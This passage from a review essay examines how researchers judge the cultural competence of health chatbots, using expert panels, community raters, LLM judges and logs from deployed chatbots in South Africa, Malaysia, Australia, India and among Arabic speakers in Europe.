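Forane and colleagues justify the Bible verses with South Africa's census, in which most people identify as Christian. This leaves out Muslims, Hindus and people with no religion, as well as Christians who don't want a chatbot to quote the Bible at them. The paper names reverence for ancestors as part of the country's cultural context, and says colonisation hindered traditional healing by criminalising it. Yet the rewriting had a separate step for scripture and none for ancestral traditions.

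Ubuntu probably excludes fewer people, but someone can value it and still struggle with its obligations. One test user has just left school, has become the family's main earner, and wants "to live a bit". Advice to contribute more to the family would not help this user much.

The user who feared being cast out is a more serious case. Karabo replied that it is important to do things that make you happy, even if others want something different. Forane and colleagues suggest that a reply closer to Ubuntu would have begun, "Your family values you, even if they don't always express it clearly." Karabo cannot verify this. If the family really is about to throw the person out, the sentence is false and could persuade them to stay somewhere unsafe. It would then serve them worse than Karabo's original reply, despite being closer to Ubuntu.

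Language also excludes people. A user who selects Setswana from Karabo's menu gets a Setswana greeting from a fixed list, but the researchers tested the conversations only in English.

### A simulated patient who speaks Malay

In *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model*, Ismail, Azman and colleagues (2026) built a model that plays a patient so that medical students in Malaysia can practise taking a history. The model gives no health advice, but its designers faced a similar problem in judging its output, because it has to talk like Malaysian patients.

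GPT-5 wrote 63,250 pairs of doctor's questions and patient's answers in English and Malay, covering nine areas of internal medicine. Medical specialists reviewed 59,184 of these pairs and scored each question and answer from 1 to 5. The average was 4.52 for questions and 4.58 for answers. The team discarded a pair if its question or answer scored 1 or 2. This and a final technical check removed 298 of the reviewed pairs, about 0.5 per cent.

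The roster lists 24 specialists, an average of nearly 2,500 pairs each, and the scores suggest that some of the reviewing was cursory. The only cardiologist had 2,843 pairs to review. Scores for the cardiology questions averaged 3.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is what a reviewer would produce by giving a 4 to about 99 questions in every 100 and a 3 to the rest. Where several specialists covered an area, they settled disagreements in discussion and recorded only the final score, so Ismail and colleagues could not calculate how well the specialists had agreed.

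The rubric covered clinical relevance, accuracy, clarity, completeness and human-likeness, but had no criterion for culture. In their written comments, however, the specialists wanted patients to call diabetes medicine *ubat kencing manis* (literally "sweet urine medicine") and chills *seram sejuk*. They noted that real patients usually mention one symptom at a time, and say where a pain spreads instead of giving its anatomical direction. They also noticed that one patient claimed to take a drug called "uric acid", although no such drug exists.

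The team then trained a Malaysian version of Meta's Llama model on the dialogues. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the model's answers for 250 simulated patients who were not in the training data. The answers averaged 4.77 out of 5, compared with 4.68 for the same model without the extra training. The researchers report no margin of error for the 0.09 difference. As with Karabo, the experts had rated only the training material, and no clinician rated the finished model's answers.

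The researchers acknowledge that even a perfect score would not have shown that the model represents Malaysian patients in general, for three reasons. Many people in Malaysia mix Malay and English within a sentence, but the researchers did not test whether the model could do so. The data contain no Mandarin or Tamil. The researchers also did not systematically record the simulated patients' ethnicity or check for stereotypes, so they can't say whether the model portrays any ethnic group fairly.

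### Baby Coming You Ready

Aboriginal people had a much larger part in Baby Coming You Ready, a programme for Aboriginal mothers in Western Australia. Many Aboriginal mothers there have reason to distrust a clinic's questions. Australian governments systematically removed Aboriginal children from their families until the 1970s, and women have told researchers that standard screening makes them feel judged and afraid of losing a child.

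*The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI* (Wang, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme as co-designed and guided by a panel of Indigenous Elders, health professionals and Indigenous midwives. A mother uses a tablet that shows pictures and plays questions in Aboriginal voices. She selects the pictures that match her life, decides which strengths and worries matter most, and works out what she wants to do about them. In a pilot, some midwives and managers were unsure how to use these answers and relied on a single risk score instead.

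The AI is meant to help with that problem by predicting, from 20 of the mother's answers, whether she has high psychological distress. It then shows the clinician which answers raised or lowered the estimate. Answers about self-blame, loneliness, making her family proud, managing day to day and sleeping badly were among the most influential. The AI is not a chatbot and gives the mother no advice. Wang and colleagues intend the display to prompt conversation, not to serve as a diagnosis.

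The team had usable records from only 288 mothers, so they used generative AI to create artificial records for training. They then tested the model on real records they had held back. It classified 86.7 per cent of mothers correctly, compared with 83.6 per cent without the artificial records. With or without the artificial records, the model gave a randomly chosen mother with high distress a higher risk than a randomly chosen mother without it about 93 per cent of the time.

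These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the 20 questions using all the data before they set any aside for testing. They have not tested the model on mothers outside the pilot, and they say it needs such a test before any clinic uses it.

The standard of correctness is also awkward for a programme that wants clinicians to look beyond risk scores. The model counts as correct if it reproduces a mother's result on the K5, a five-question scale on which 12 points or more means high distress. Researchers have validated the K5 with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, so it is a reasonable choice, but a clinic could ask the five questions itself. The AI would have to be useful for the explanation it gives the clinician, and the team has not yet tested whether mothers or midwives find that explanation accurate or useful.

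### Who had the authority to speak for a community

The projects differ most in who could decide what counted as suitable, and in whether anyone could reject the result.

| Project | Who shaped the cultural content | Who assessed it | Effect of a bad assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity advice | Nobody, since the models were general ones | Two paediatricians | A lower score |
| Karabo | Researchers, a language model and psychologists | Three psychologists, using training samples | None on the scripture |
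| Malay patient | Clinical educators and GPT-5 | 24 specialists, using training dialogues | Removal of the dialogue |
| Baby Coming You Ready | A panel including Elders and Indigenous midwives | For the AI, researchers using K5 results | Not yet settled |

The Malaysian specialists had real power over individual dialogues, but they judged them as doctors, and nobody had asked patients whether the simulated patients sounded like them. The psychologists who rated Karabo's training data had relevant knowledge, and two of them worked in African psychology, but the researchers could and did overrule them.

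Baby Coming You Ready has the strongest claim to represent a community, because Elders and Indigenous midwives guide the programme and the mothers describe their own lives. That claim is stronger for the picture-based assessment than for the AI added to it, because a community's approval of a programme does not extend to a model built from the programme's data. A computer ranked the 345 recorded variables, and the programme's research team and health practitioners reduced the top 31 to 20. Wang and colleagues do not report that the Elders approved the chosen variables or could veto a prediction. They say the clinicians' display still needs Aboriginal-led design and testing, and clinical use would require Aboriginal governance.

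### What a panel can detect

Professionals are good at finding certain faults. A doctor can spot an invented drug, and a clinician who hears patients every day knows that they say "sweet urine" and not "diabetes mellitus". A psychologist can object when a counsellor introduces religion uninvited. A panel reading Karabo's conversations might have noticed that a user who wondered whether life had any purpose was never asked about suicide. These are reasons to have experts read the finished system's replies. Neither the Ubuntu nor the Malay team reports having experts read them for cultural fit.

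Certifying that a system suits a culture is a different matter, partly because of numbers. Suppose that one in five people in a community would object to some feature, and that a panel consists of members chosen at random. The chance that nobody on a panel of three would object is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

A panel of three would therefore miss the objection about half the time. With 24 members, the chance of missing it falls to about 0.5 per cent. But no panel of specialists is a random sample. Its members have had years of the same kind of education, usually earn more than their patients, and may share a first language or religion. If the people who would object are mostly poor or speak Tamil at home, 24 consultants could miss the objection as easily as three. Even members of a culture may not represent the rest of it, as with the high-caste men in Nepal who objected to a question about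 suicide.

Adding experts would not give the panel authority either, because under cultural safety the people receiving care make the decision. Members of the public can judge adapted material, as Arabic speakers have done with AI-adapted therapy texts, and they may reject something every psychologist liked. Any group of recipients given a veto over Karabo's cultural fit would have to include South Africans of different faiths, languages and family circumstances. The user whose family might cast them out would be a good test case for this group.

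## Ratings and choices by the people the advice is for

Only the people who receive health advice can say whether they would follow it. Researchers have collected these judgements from people who use chatbots in three Indian languages, staff at a campus in Bangalore, and Arabic speakers in Europe. In the Bangalore study, many participants preferred treatment that would not help them.

### Samiksha and its raters

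Hamna and colleagues used interviews with five civil-society organisations to draw up eight themes for Samiksha, their test of health chatbots. The themes include maternal health and care for older people. Fifteen native speakers, five each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then wrote 810 questions. Many are about family as much as illness. In one, a woman who had a caesarean six years ago wants a vaginal birth this time, and everyone is telling her to have another child. In another, someone has heard that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children.

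The writers worked from sample questions, which influenced what they wrote. For instance, a sample about snakebite prompted several questions about rat bites. Their questions also tended to be less urgent than the ones people ask in practice.

Qwen3 from Alibaba, Llama 3.1 405B from Meta and Sarvam-M from an Indian company each answered all 810 questions. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the answers. They chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and recorded a spoken explanation for each choice. They also compared answers in pairs and picked the one they personally preferred.

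The organisations had asked for attention to users' families, but the researchers condensed their advice into four criteria that non-experts could apply, none of which is named "culture". Culture enters the evaluation through the people who wrote the questions and the people who rated the answers. For example, a rater who has argued with older relatives about breastfeeding may mark down a reply that doesn't take relatives into account.

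The drawback is that the score doesn't separate culture from other qualities. A reply rated "somewhat" helpful may have ignored the family, or it may just have been vague. The spoken explanations could show which, but Hamna and colleagues don't report how many mentioned culture. They say that raters penalised missing information, factual errors and weak use of the language. A high score is therefore good evidence that some Kannada speakers found an answer useful, but only indirect evidence of cultural competence.

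A larger version of the test partly fixes this. In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues describe 23,000 questions in 11 languages on health, law, education and finance, with 150,000 human assessments of 17 models. The rubric now includes local or cultural knowledge and trustworthiness, and experts also review answers.

In *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a partner in the work, gives an example of what a test of correctness alone would miss. A woman writes in a mixture of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She does not want to send him to jail, but she wants to be safe. The chatbot replies in English, cites the domestic violence law and tells her how to complain to an official. The law exists and the advice is correct, but the reply does not address her dilemma. CIP's preferred replies use her mixture of languages, offer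 a confidential helpline and explain that a protection order is different from sending him to jail.

### Why LLM judges disagreed with the raters

Hamna and colleagues also had two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, score the answers on the same four criteria. Each judge's scores correlated with the human raters' at only about 0.13, while the two judges' scores correlated with each other at about 0.40. Squaring these correlations shows that each judge shared less than 2 per cent of the variation in its scores with the human raters, compared with about 16 per cent with the other judge.

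All the judges, human and machine, ranked Llama last in the paired comparisons but disagreed about first place. People ranked Qwen3 first, while GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M first. As a judge, Sarvam-M ranked Qwen3 above its own answers, so simple self-preference does not explain the disagreement.

The LLM judges agreed with the human raters most on accuracy (0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for Sarvam-M) and least on helpfulness (0.09 and 0.02). The raters found accuracy hard to judge, so an LLM judge that disagrees with them about a drug may well be right. But they are much better placed to judge what helps them, so the low agreement on helpfulness makes it harder to justify replacing them with LLM judges.

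Some of the gap must come from noise, because people are inconsistent and disagree with one another. Even a perfect judge, whose scores matched the opinion that raters share, could not correlate perfectly with any one of them. If the raters' errors are independent, the limit is:

Highest possible correlation with one rater = √(correlation between two raters)

Samiksha's data can't be used to calculate the correlation between two raters, because the researchers merged all the ratings into one set. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses Pariksha, an earlier evaluation in which three people rated each answer independently. Pariksha covers eight Indian languages, with questions about health, finance and everyday life. Five LLM judges scored the same 1,182 answers. The table gives the average correlation for pairs of human raters and pairs of LLM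 judges.

| What they judged | Two people | Two LLM judges | One person and one LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer did the task | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer made things up | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

If any two of Samiksha's raters correlated at 0.36, a perfect judge would reach √0.36, or 0.60, and a judge as inconsistent as a typical person would reach 0.36. The actual judges reached 0.13. Noise alone would explain that figure only if two raters correlated at 0.13², or about 0.02, which is almost random. Noise is a reason not to expect a correlation near 1, but it probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

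The judges' leniency is another possible cause. Both gave nearly every answer close to full marks, and their scores varied about a quarter as much as people's, relative to the average. Suppose that people mark down 30 answers out of 100, and a judge marks down only two, both among those 30. The judge's correlation with the people is just 0.22. Two lenient judges can still correlate strongly with each other if they mark down the same few answers, so leniency could explain much of the difference between 0.13 and 0.40.

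Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by training three open models on ratings from the community. Before training, the spread of the models' scores was about a third of the spread of people's scores. After training, it was slightly larger than people's, but the average correlation between the models' scores and people's rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. The models had learned to give more low marks, but mostly not to the answers that people marked down.

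Paired comparisons also avoid this problem, since a judge that would rate both answers highly still has to choose one. On Samiksha's pairs, kappa was 0.45 between LLM judges and 0.13 between LLM judges and people. The instructions may explain part of that difference, since people chose by personal preference, while the researchers told the LLM judges to consider accuracy, completeness and safety. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an evaluation in Indian languages with higher agreement. The average kappa between people and an LLM judge was 0.49 for paired comparisons and 0.31 for direct scoring.

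The gap found with GPT-4o, an old model, remains with the newest judges. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two people without clinical training compared pairs of answers to 120 health questions. Four LLM judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, agreed with them less than they agreed with each other.

A developer should not take agreement among several LLM judges as evidence that a community would approve. To find out how well an LLM judge can replace human raters, researchers need at least two independent human ratings per answer. They could then separately analyze the answers on which people agree. *Beyond correlation* (2024) did this for other tasks and found that a machine judge's shortcomings became clearer as the human labels became more consistent.

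### When people prefer the wrong treatment

The raters may still be wrong about medicine. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) studied conditions for which Indian patients often get more treatment than guidelines recommend. They recruited 200 adults on a large institutional campus in Bangalore, from researchers and engineers to drivers, cleaners and kitchen staff.

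Each participant read WhatsApp-style conversations about a man with a cold, a toddler with viral diarrhoea and a young woman with tension headaches. For each case, two unnamed chatbots, in separate conversations, asked similar questions and made the same correct diagnosis but recommended different treatments. The participant then said which advice they would accept.

The man with the cold is 35 and has a cough, a runny nose, mild aches and a fever below 100°F (37.8°C). The researchers and two local doctors wrote three endings to his conversation, paraphrased here.

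| Ending | Advice |
|---|---|
| Guideline | Take paracetamol if the fever goes above 100°F. Inhale steam, rest and drink more. |
| Local habit | Take an antibiotic once a day for five days. Inhale steam, rest and drink plenty. |
| Guideline with an added sentence | This treatment is better than antibiotics, which are for bacterial infections and not for colds. Then the same advice as in the guideline ending. |

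Antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds, and overusing them helps bacteria become resistant. But the man's fever is too low for paracetamol, so the ending that follows the guideline gives him nothing to take yet. One participant asked why anyone would miss work to see a doctor and be told to rest. Another said a chatbot that began by telling people they didn't need medicine "seems like a scam".

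In the first phase, 100 people chose between the guideline and local-habit endings. In the second, another 100 chose between the local-habit ending and the guideline ending with the added sentence. The researchers took each person's preference to be the kind of advice that person chose in at least two of the three cases. The figures are percentages.

| Preference | Phase 1, guideline alone | Phase 2, sentence added |
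|---|---|---|
| Guideline advice | 46 | 85 |
| Overtreatment | 54 | 15 |
| Guideline advice in all three cases | 11 | 43 |
| Overtreatment in all three cases | 23 | 2 |

The 54 per cent in the first phase is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The difference by education is much clearer, with 72 per cent of people who had left education by the end of school choosing overtreatment, compared with 36 per cent of those with a degree.

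This is the strongest evidence so far that acceptability can't stand in for quality. The argument holds even where only a minority preferred the wrong advice, because a sound measure of medical quality would have favoured the guideline advice in every case. Even graduates preferred the wrong advice more than a third of the time. A developer who trained a chatbot on the choices of the less educated group would teach it to recommend antibiotics for colds. Participants' preferences would be useful if clinicians first removed the antibiotic ending, leaving a choice between the two safe ones, but Raghunath and colleagues never compared those two directly.

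Participants had mostly learned their preference for antibiotics from doctors, so it would be wrong to call it a traditional Indian belief. One participant said, "My doctor always gives antibiotics for fever." The researchers cite a survey in which up to 88 per cent of Indian doctors reported prescribing antibiotics for viral infections. An answer that accommodated this preference as part of Indian culture would repeat the doctors' mistake of treating viral infections with antibiotics.

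Raghunath and colleagues give no percentages by education for the second phase, but their effect size is consistent with roughly 72 per cent of the less educated group and 96 per cent of graduates choosing the guideline advice. On that estimate, the less educated group's share rose more, from 28 to 72 per cent, but was still well below the graduates' share. These figures are only approximate, because another published statistic implies a wider gap.

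The added sentence acknowledged a local practice, gave a reason, and contradicted the rival chatbot, whose advice the participant could see alongside it. Real users usually see only one reply, so the effect could be smaller in practice. Testing a sentence that only acknowledged the practice against one that only explained the medicine would show which part mattered. Still, the change was large for one added sentence, and it required no concession on treatment.

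Some people disliked the explanation. One said that doctors in India have no time to discuss alternatives, and thought the shorter reply was more competent. Another said he needed medicine because he could not miss two days at the office. His reason is more useful to a developer than his choice. The antibiotic would not get him back to work any sooner, but a better reply could discuss how to manage his symptoms if he has to go in.

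### A friendly voice and wrong advice

Cultural fit can also make people less careful. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan screenshots of four chatbots that gave the same information in different voices. The workers, women known as ASHAs, advise families on matters such as vaccination and childbirth. One chatbot told stories about a fellow ASHA, one reported what most local ASHAs did, one stated plain facts, and one spoke for the health department.

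Each worker first said which chatbots she preferred, then read correct and incorrect replies and said whether she would follow them. Some questions had a clear answer in the official training, while others concerned harder situations, such as a family that opposes a hospital birth. The figures are percentages.

| Voice | Comparisons won | Wrong advice followed, clear questions | Wrong advice followed, harder situations |
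|---|---|---|---|
| A fellow ASHA's story | 87 | 90 | 100 |
| What most local ASHAs do | 59 | 57 | 80 |
| Plain facts | 36 | 56 | 53 |
| Health department | 18 | 9 | 7 |

The workers accepted about 90 per cent of the health department voice's correct advice, so they were not simply rejecting whatever it told them. The percentages in the table work out at 34 of 36 wrong replies accepted from the fellow ASHA and 2 of 25 from the department. These numbers are small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance.

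One reason may be that the workers could check official advice against their training but not a story about a colleague. One wrong reply described an ASHA, invented by the researchers, who worked at the worker's own health centre and had stopped urging a hospital birth when the family resisted. A real chatbot that invented such a colleague would be deceiving its users, even if it sounded familiar to them.

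Wadhwa and colleagues propose measuring calibrated trust, the share of correct advice that people follow minus the share of wrong advice they follow. On clear questions, the fellow ASHA's voice scored −15 points (75 − 90), and the health department's about 81. The measure would usefully supplement any rating of cultural fit, because the most popular voice scored lowest on these questions.

### Therapy texts adapted by AI or by a psychologist

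In *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*, Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026) asked whether AI could do the slow work of adapting therapy material for refugees and immigrants. They used two Swedish texts from online cognitive behavioural therapy courses. One teaches exposure, in which people gradually face what they fear, and the other teaches people to notice their automatic thoughts.

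An AI system and a psychologist each translated both texts into Arabic and adapted them using Bernal's eight dimensions. The psychologist, who was originally from Syria and had done such work before, took four and a half hours, including two for checking.

The raters were 128 Arabic-speaking immigrants and refugees, nearly all living in Sweden, Denmark or Germany. Each read two of the four texts, in a random arrangement and without knowing who or what had produced them. After each text they completed the Cultural Relevance Questionnaire, which researchers had originally developed for an online depression programme in Colombia. It has five statements, which the raters scored from 1 (none of the components are there) to 5 (all of them are):

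- The exercise uses expressions of emotion and behaviour that are familiar to the group.
- It reflects the group's people and circumstances, including political and economic ones.
- Its goals suit someone from that culture, for instance through examples and stories.
- It uses symbols and ideas that the group shares, such as its ways of expressing depression.
- It uses relevant dialect or everyday speech.

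The total score ranges from 5 to 25. Most of the statements are about whether cultural material is present, and none is about whether it is accurate or whether the exercise would help. A reader could therefore give a high score to a text full of proverbs even if they found the proverbs tiresome. The questionnaire's developers meant it for both users and experts. In *No implementation without cultural adaptation*, two psychologists completed it, while Demetry and colleagues gave it to members of the public and measured acceptability separately with eight questions about matters such as effort, confidence and liking.

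For the first text that people read, the AI versions averaged about 18.5 and the psychologist's about 16.8. The published table lists 16.81 as the average for only one of his texts, but the test results make sense only if it is his average for both. The effect size, eta squared, was 0.045:

Eta squared = variation explained by who adapted the text / total variation = 0.045

Whether AI or the psychologist adapted the text accounted for 4.5 per cent of the variation in scores. Other factors, including differences between readers, accounted for the rest. If one person rated an AI text and another rated one of the psychologist's, the AI text would score higher about 62 per cent of the time.

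For the second text, the averages were 18.2 and 17.9, and eta squared was 0.001. People may have judged the second text by comparison with the first, or they may have been tired. Chance could also explain the change. With 64 ratings on each side, the true difference could plausibly be between 0.3 and 3.1 points on the first reading, and between −1.2 and 1.7 on the second. An advantage for AI of 0.3 to 1.7 points would fit both results. Acceptability did not differ significantly on either reading.

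Demetry and colleagues conclude that people may find the two kinds of adaptation similarly relevant, although failing to find a difference does not prove that none exists. *Comparing AI and human-generated health messages in an Arabic cultural context* had a similar result for road-safety messages in the United Arab Emirates. People rated the human-generated messages slightly clearer, but their ratings of quality showed no difference.

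The experiment compared AI with only one psychologist. More raters would give a more precise estimate of how well he did, but wouldn't show how a colleague from Iraq or Morocco might have adapted the same texts. The AI results are limited in the same way, since another model or prompt could have produced different adaptations. The experiment also didn't include a plain translation, so the scores can't show whether either adaptation improved on the Swedish original.

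The exclusions are a bigger worry. Of the 581 people who completed the experiment, the researchers excluded 453, or 78 per cent, because they were not Arabic-speaking immigrants or refugees or had finished in under ten minutes. The paper doesn't say how many were excluded for each reason. Removing people who could not read Arabic does no harm, but removing quick readers might. If one version was easier to read quickly than the other, the people left in the two groups would no longer be comparable.

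### What community raters can and cannot judge

People can answer some questions about a text that a clinician can't answer for them. They can judge whether it sounds like something a person in their town would say, and they can say whether they understood it, whether it annoyed them and what would stop them from following it.

The people the advice is for are poorly placed to judge whether a treatment works. Only two of the 100 people in the first phase in Bangalore mentioned, as a reason for their choice, that antibiotics do not work against viruses. The Arabic-speaking raters could say that an exposure exercise felt familiar, but not whether it would reduce anyone's anxiety, because they were not patients and most had no reason to try it.

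The treatment a chatbot recommends can affect how people rate its tone. The Bangalore chatbots talked in much the same way, and the researchers swapped the small differences in wording between them. Participants nevertheless described the one that overtreated as smarter, "more empathetic" and more human, apparently because they liked its advice. Separate rubric items for empathy, trust and usefulness may therefore all measure whether the rater agrees with the prescription. Researchers could check this by asking people to rate the conversation before they see the recommended treatment.

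How much weight ratings deserve also depends on who gives them, and all three samples leave out many of the people who most need advice. The 15 people who wrote Samiksha's questions were regular chatbot users, and all but one had at least an undergraduate education. The Bangalore participants were 30 on average, about 70 per cent were men, and all were affiliated with the same institution, but many had no degree, which is how the researchers found the difference by education. Among the Arabic speakers, 74 per cent had a degree and about a third were born in the countries where they now live. Recently arrived refugees with little schooling might have found both versions of the texts hard to read.

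People who can't read had little chance to take part, except in Bangalore, where the researchers read the conversations aloud on request. The ASHAs in Rajasthan are rural women, but they took part as health workers who pass advice on to families. Older people are almost entirely missing from Samiksha. Care for them is one of its eight themes, but nobody who wrote the questions was over 36. One writer asks how to manage meals in a house where the elderly need separate arrangements, but the elderly relatives themselves might have asked something different.

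## Evidence from chatbots in use

The raters in Bangalore and Rajasthan judged conversations that researchers had written. When people type their own questions, researchers can also see the users' wording and where a chatbot misunderstands it. The most detailed evidence of this kind on cultural competence comes from Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved part of Mumbai. The Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health charity in the city, developed it.

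### How Myna Bolo works

Women can write to Myna Bolo in English, Hindi, Marathi or Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English and typed in the Latin alphabet). The system identifies the topic of a question, finds relevant passages in a library of medical documents and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. It can also pass a question to a human expert.

Deva, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?*, studied an earlier version, a web app built on GPT-4. It handled each question in three steps:

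1. A model corrected the spelling and grammar and translated the question into English, and a search found related passages in Myna's documents.
2. GPT-4 wrote an answer in the role of an Indian woman gynaecologist with over 25 years' experience. Its instructions told it to be compassionate, to gather information step by step and not to prescribe drugs.
3. The program turned the answer into simple Hinglish and replaced medical terms with local words from a dictionary.

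The researchers read 2,118 questions and answers from late December 2023 to mid-March 2024. They also held focus groups with the women and interviewed Myna's health staff and developers.

Myna paid the women to test the chatbot and told them to ask about family planning, pregnancy and periods. One found it very hard to think of questions, so she asked her sister, in-laws and neighbours for ideas. The 18 participants described in the paper were all married and educated to at least the tenth grade. The logs are therefore good evidence of how women in the area word a question, but weaker evidence of what they most want to know, and they show little about what an unmarried teenager would ask.

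### What the designers learned about cultural sensitivity

Deva and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on health communication. The surface structure of a message includes its language, greetings and references to food. Its deep structure concerns the values, beliefs and pressures that affect what people do.

Myna's staff could fix many surface problems quickly. They added "Namaste" to the start of replies and made the chatbot use *aap*, the respectful word for "you", instead of the familiar *tu*. A doctor found it too explicit when the chatbot said that a contraceptive sponge "is put" into the vagina, and suggested the word for "use". She also noticed that it called a doctor *swaasthya seva pradaata* (health service provider), a phrase many users would not understand.

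Misread questions were harder to fix. "Baccha kyu nahi rukta" means "Why can't I get pregnant?", but the chatbot misread it as "Why doesn't the baby stop crying?" Another woman asked how important her job was for family planning. The translation step changed "my job" to "your job", so the chatbot explained how important its own work was.

Problems of deep structure were less obvious because the replies could sound reasonable. When a user asked whether condoms cause HIV, the chatbot began with "Yes" and then said that people should use a condom every time. Deva and colleagues call the reply scientifically accurate but a missed chance to correct a myth. That judgment is too generous, because anyone who had asked a yes-or-no question would think the chatbot had confirmed the myth.

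Another user asked whether Muslims accept family planning. The chatbot listed condoms and sterilisation among the methods that Islam permits. The researchers thought it had handled the question diplomatically, but many Islamic scholars forbid permanent sterilisation unless there is a medical need. A woman who relied on the answer could choose an irreversible procedure, believing that her religion allowed it. The chatbot did suggest talking to a religious leader, which reduces the risk.

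Accommodating a user's wishes was sometimes the wrong aim. When a user who wanted only a boy asked how to have one, the chatbot said that no method was reliable or scientifically proven and recommended none. But it could also overlook relevant circumstances. It told a woman with no money that she did not need any for family planning, without mentioning the free and low-cost services available in India.

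The women were frustrated when the chatbot simply told them to see a doctor, because many had nowhere else to ask. Myna responded by offering a remote consultation.

The paid testers also rarely answered the chatbot's questions. One woman asked why she was not getting pregnant, and the chatbot asked about her periods, her weight and any thyroid problems. She replied that she had no information and asked it to just explain the possible reasons. Only 9 of the 2,118 messages were general follow-ups. Paid testers had little reason to continue a conversation, so other users might answer more often. Still, a rubric that rewards questions should also check that the reply is useful to someone who doesn't answer them.

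### Questions in mixed Hindi and English

In a later study, *Understanding User Intent in Code-Mixed Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, S. Dey and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models would understand such questions better. They used 4,161 questions from a pilot with 488 women in Mumbai's informal settlements between October 2023 and December 2024. Two annotators assigned each question to one of 8 topics and one of 40 subtopics. Fifteen models then classified the questions into the same categories without seeing any examples. The table shows some of the results.

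| Model | Topic right (%) | Topic and subtopic right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 68.3 |
| Sarvam-M | 86.7 | 64.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.1 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 63.0 |
| Airavata, a small Hindi model | 58.1 | 22.6 |

The main measure, hierarchical F1, in effect gives half credit for the right topic with the wrong subtopic. GPT-5's score is therefore the average of its two percentages:

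(0.886 + 0.683) / 2 ≈ 0.784

The researchers examined errors by six of the models. Some came from taking everyday phrases literally.

| Phrase | Literal sense | What the woman meant | Models that got it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *safaiya* | Cleaning | An abortion | 2 of 6 |
| *bacha rukna* | A child stopping | Conceiving | 2 of 6 |
| *test tube karvati hai* | Has a test tube done | Fertility treatment | 0 of 6 |

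Only GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet understood the first two phrases. When someone who had been trying for a baby for a year asked a question, four models classified it as being about contraception. A chatbot that answered on that basis would give her advice on avoiding pregnancy.

Not every error was a misunderstanding. One woman asked whether the Muslim community accepts family planning. The answer key puts this question under family planning, while GPT-5 put it under cultural and religious norms, which is equally sensible. The annotators also had detailed definitions of the categories, while the models were given only the names. GPT-5 therefore probably interpreted more than 68 per cent of the questions correctly. The score also weights all subtopic errors equally, so labelling vomiting in the fifth month of pregnancy "pregnancy information" instead of "antepartum" counts as much as missing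 a request for an abortion.

The annotators put only 8 of the 4,161 questions under cultural, religious or moral norms. Culture appeared much more often in how women asked about periods or pregnancy than as the subject of a question. A test made up of questions about customs would miss most of this. But the study only tests whether a model can sort questions, and a model that recognises that *safaiya* means abortion could still lecture the woman who asked about it.

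Adding phrases to a chatbot's dictionary helps only until people use new ones. IDR's *Can AI chatbots fix India's healthcare gap?* describes Disha Didi, a chatbot for adolescent girls with a bank of nearly 20,000 real questions. Girls used so many different words for menstruation that the chatbot's makers could not keep up, and it often gave wrong replies. The makers added a helpline staffed by people from 7am to 7pm. Families often share one phone, so a father may see what his daughter has asked, and improving the chatbot's vocabulary would not prevent this.

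A chatbot can also be polite and use local language while giving wrong medical information. *Myna Bolo ('Speak' in Hindi)*, Myna's MIT Solve competition entry, includes a sample conversation with a woman worried about tuberculosis and her failure to conceive. The chatbot checks that it has understood her and acknowledges her worry, as the illness-language reading of cultural competence would require. It then tells her that tuberculosis is not a direct reason for failing to conceive, but tuberculosis can damage the fallopian tubes and is a well-known cause of infertility in India. Only someone with medical knowledge would be likely to catch this error, which is one reason to test such a chatbot against criteria written by doctors.

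### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health chatbots, contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own rubric. Doctors from many countries helped to write it. Every criterion in a rubric has a weight between −10 and +10, with negative weights for things an answer should not do. An LLM judge checks the criteria one at a time and awards the full weight if the answer meets the criterion and nothing otherwise.

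One of the questions is "Can I breastfeed in public what are the laws?" Myna Bolo replied that India has no law against it and that a shawl or *dupatta* gives privacy. In the example below, the first two criteria are based on HealthBench's rubric, while the other two and all the weights are invented. The American answer says that US law protects breastfeeding in public and that other countries' laws differ.

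| Criterion | Weight | Myna Bolo | American answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions that US law protects breastfeeding in public | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| Explains that laws differ between countries | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gives practical advice on privacy or comfort | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrongly calls public breastfeeding illegal | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 13 |

An answer could earn at most 17 points, so Myna Bolo gets 4/17 (24 per cent) and the American answer gets 13/17 (76 per cent). If the first criterion instead required the law where the user lives, and she lived in Mumbai, the ranking would reverse, with Myna Bolo getting 12/17 (71 per cent) and the American answer 5/17 (29 per cent).

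Scoring by adding up points also favours long answers, because each extra fact may meet another criterion. Myna's users tend to prefer short replies with clear next steps, and the prototype's replies averaged 123 words.

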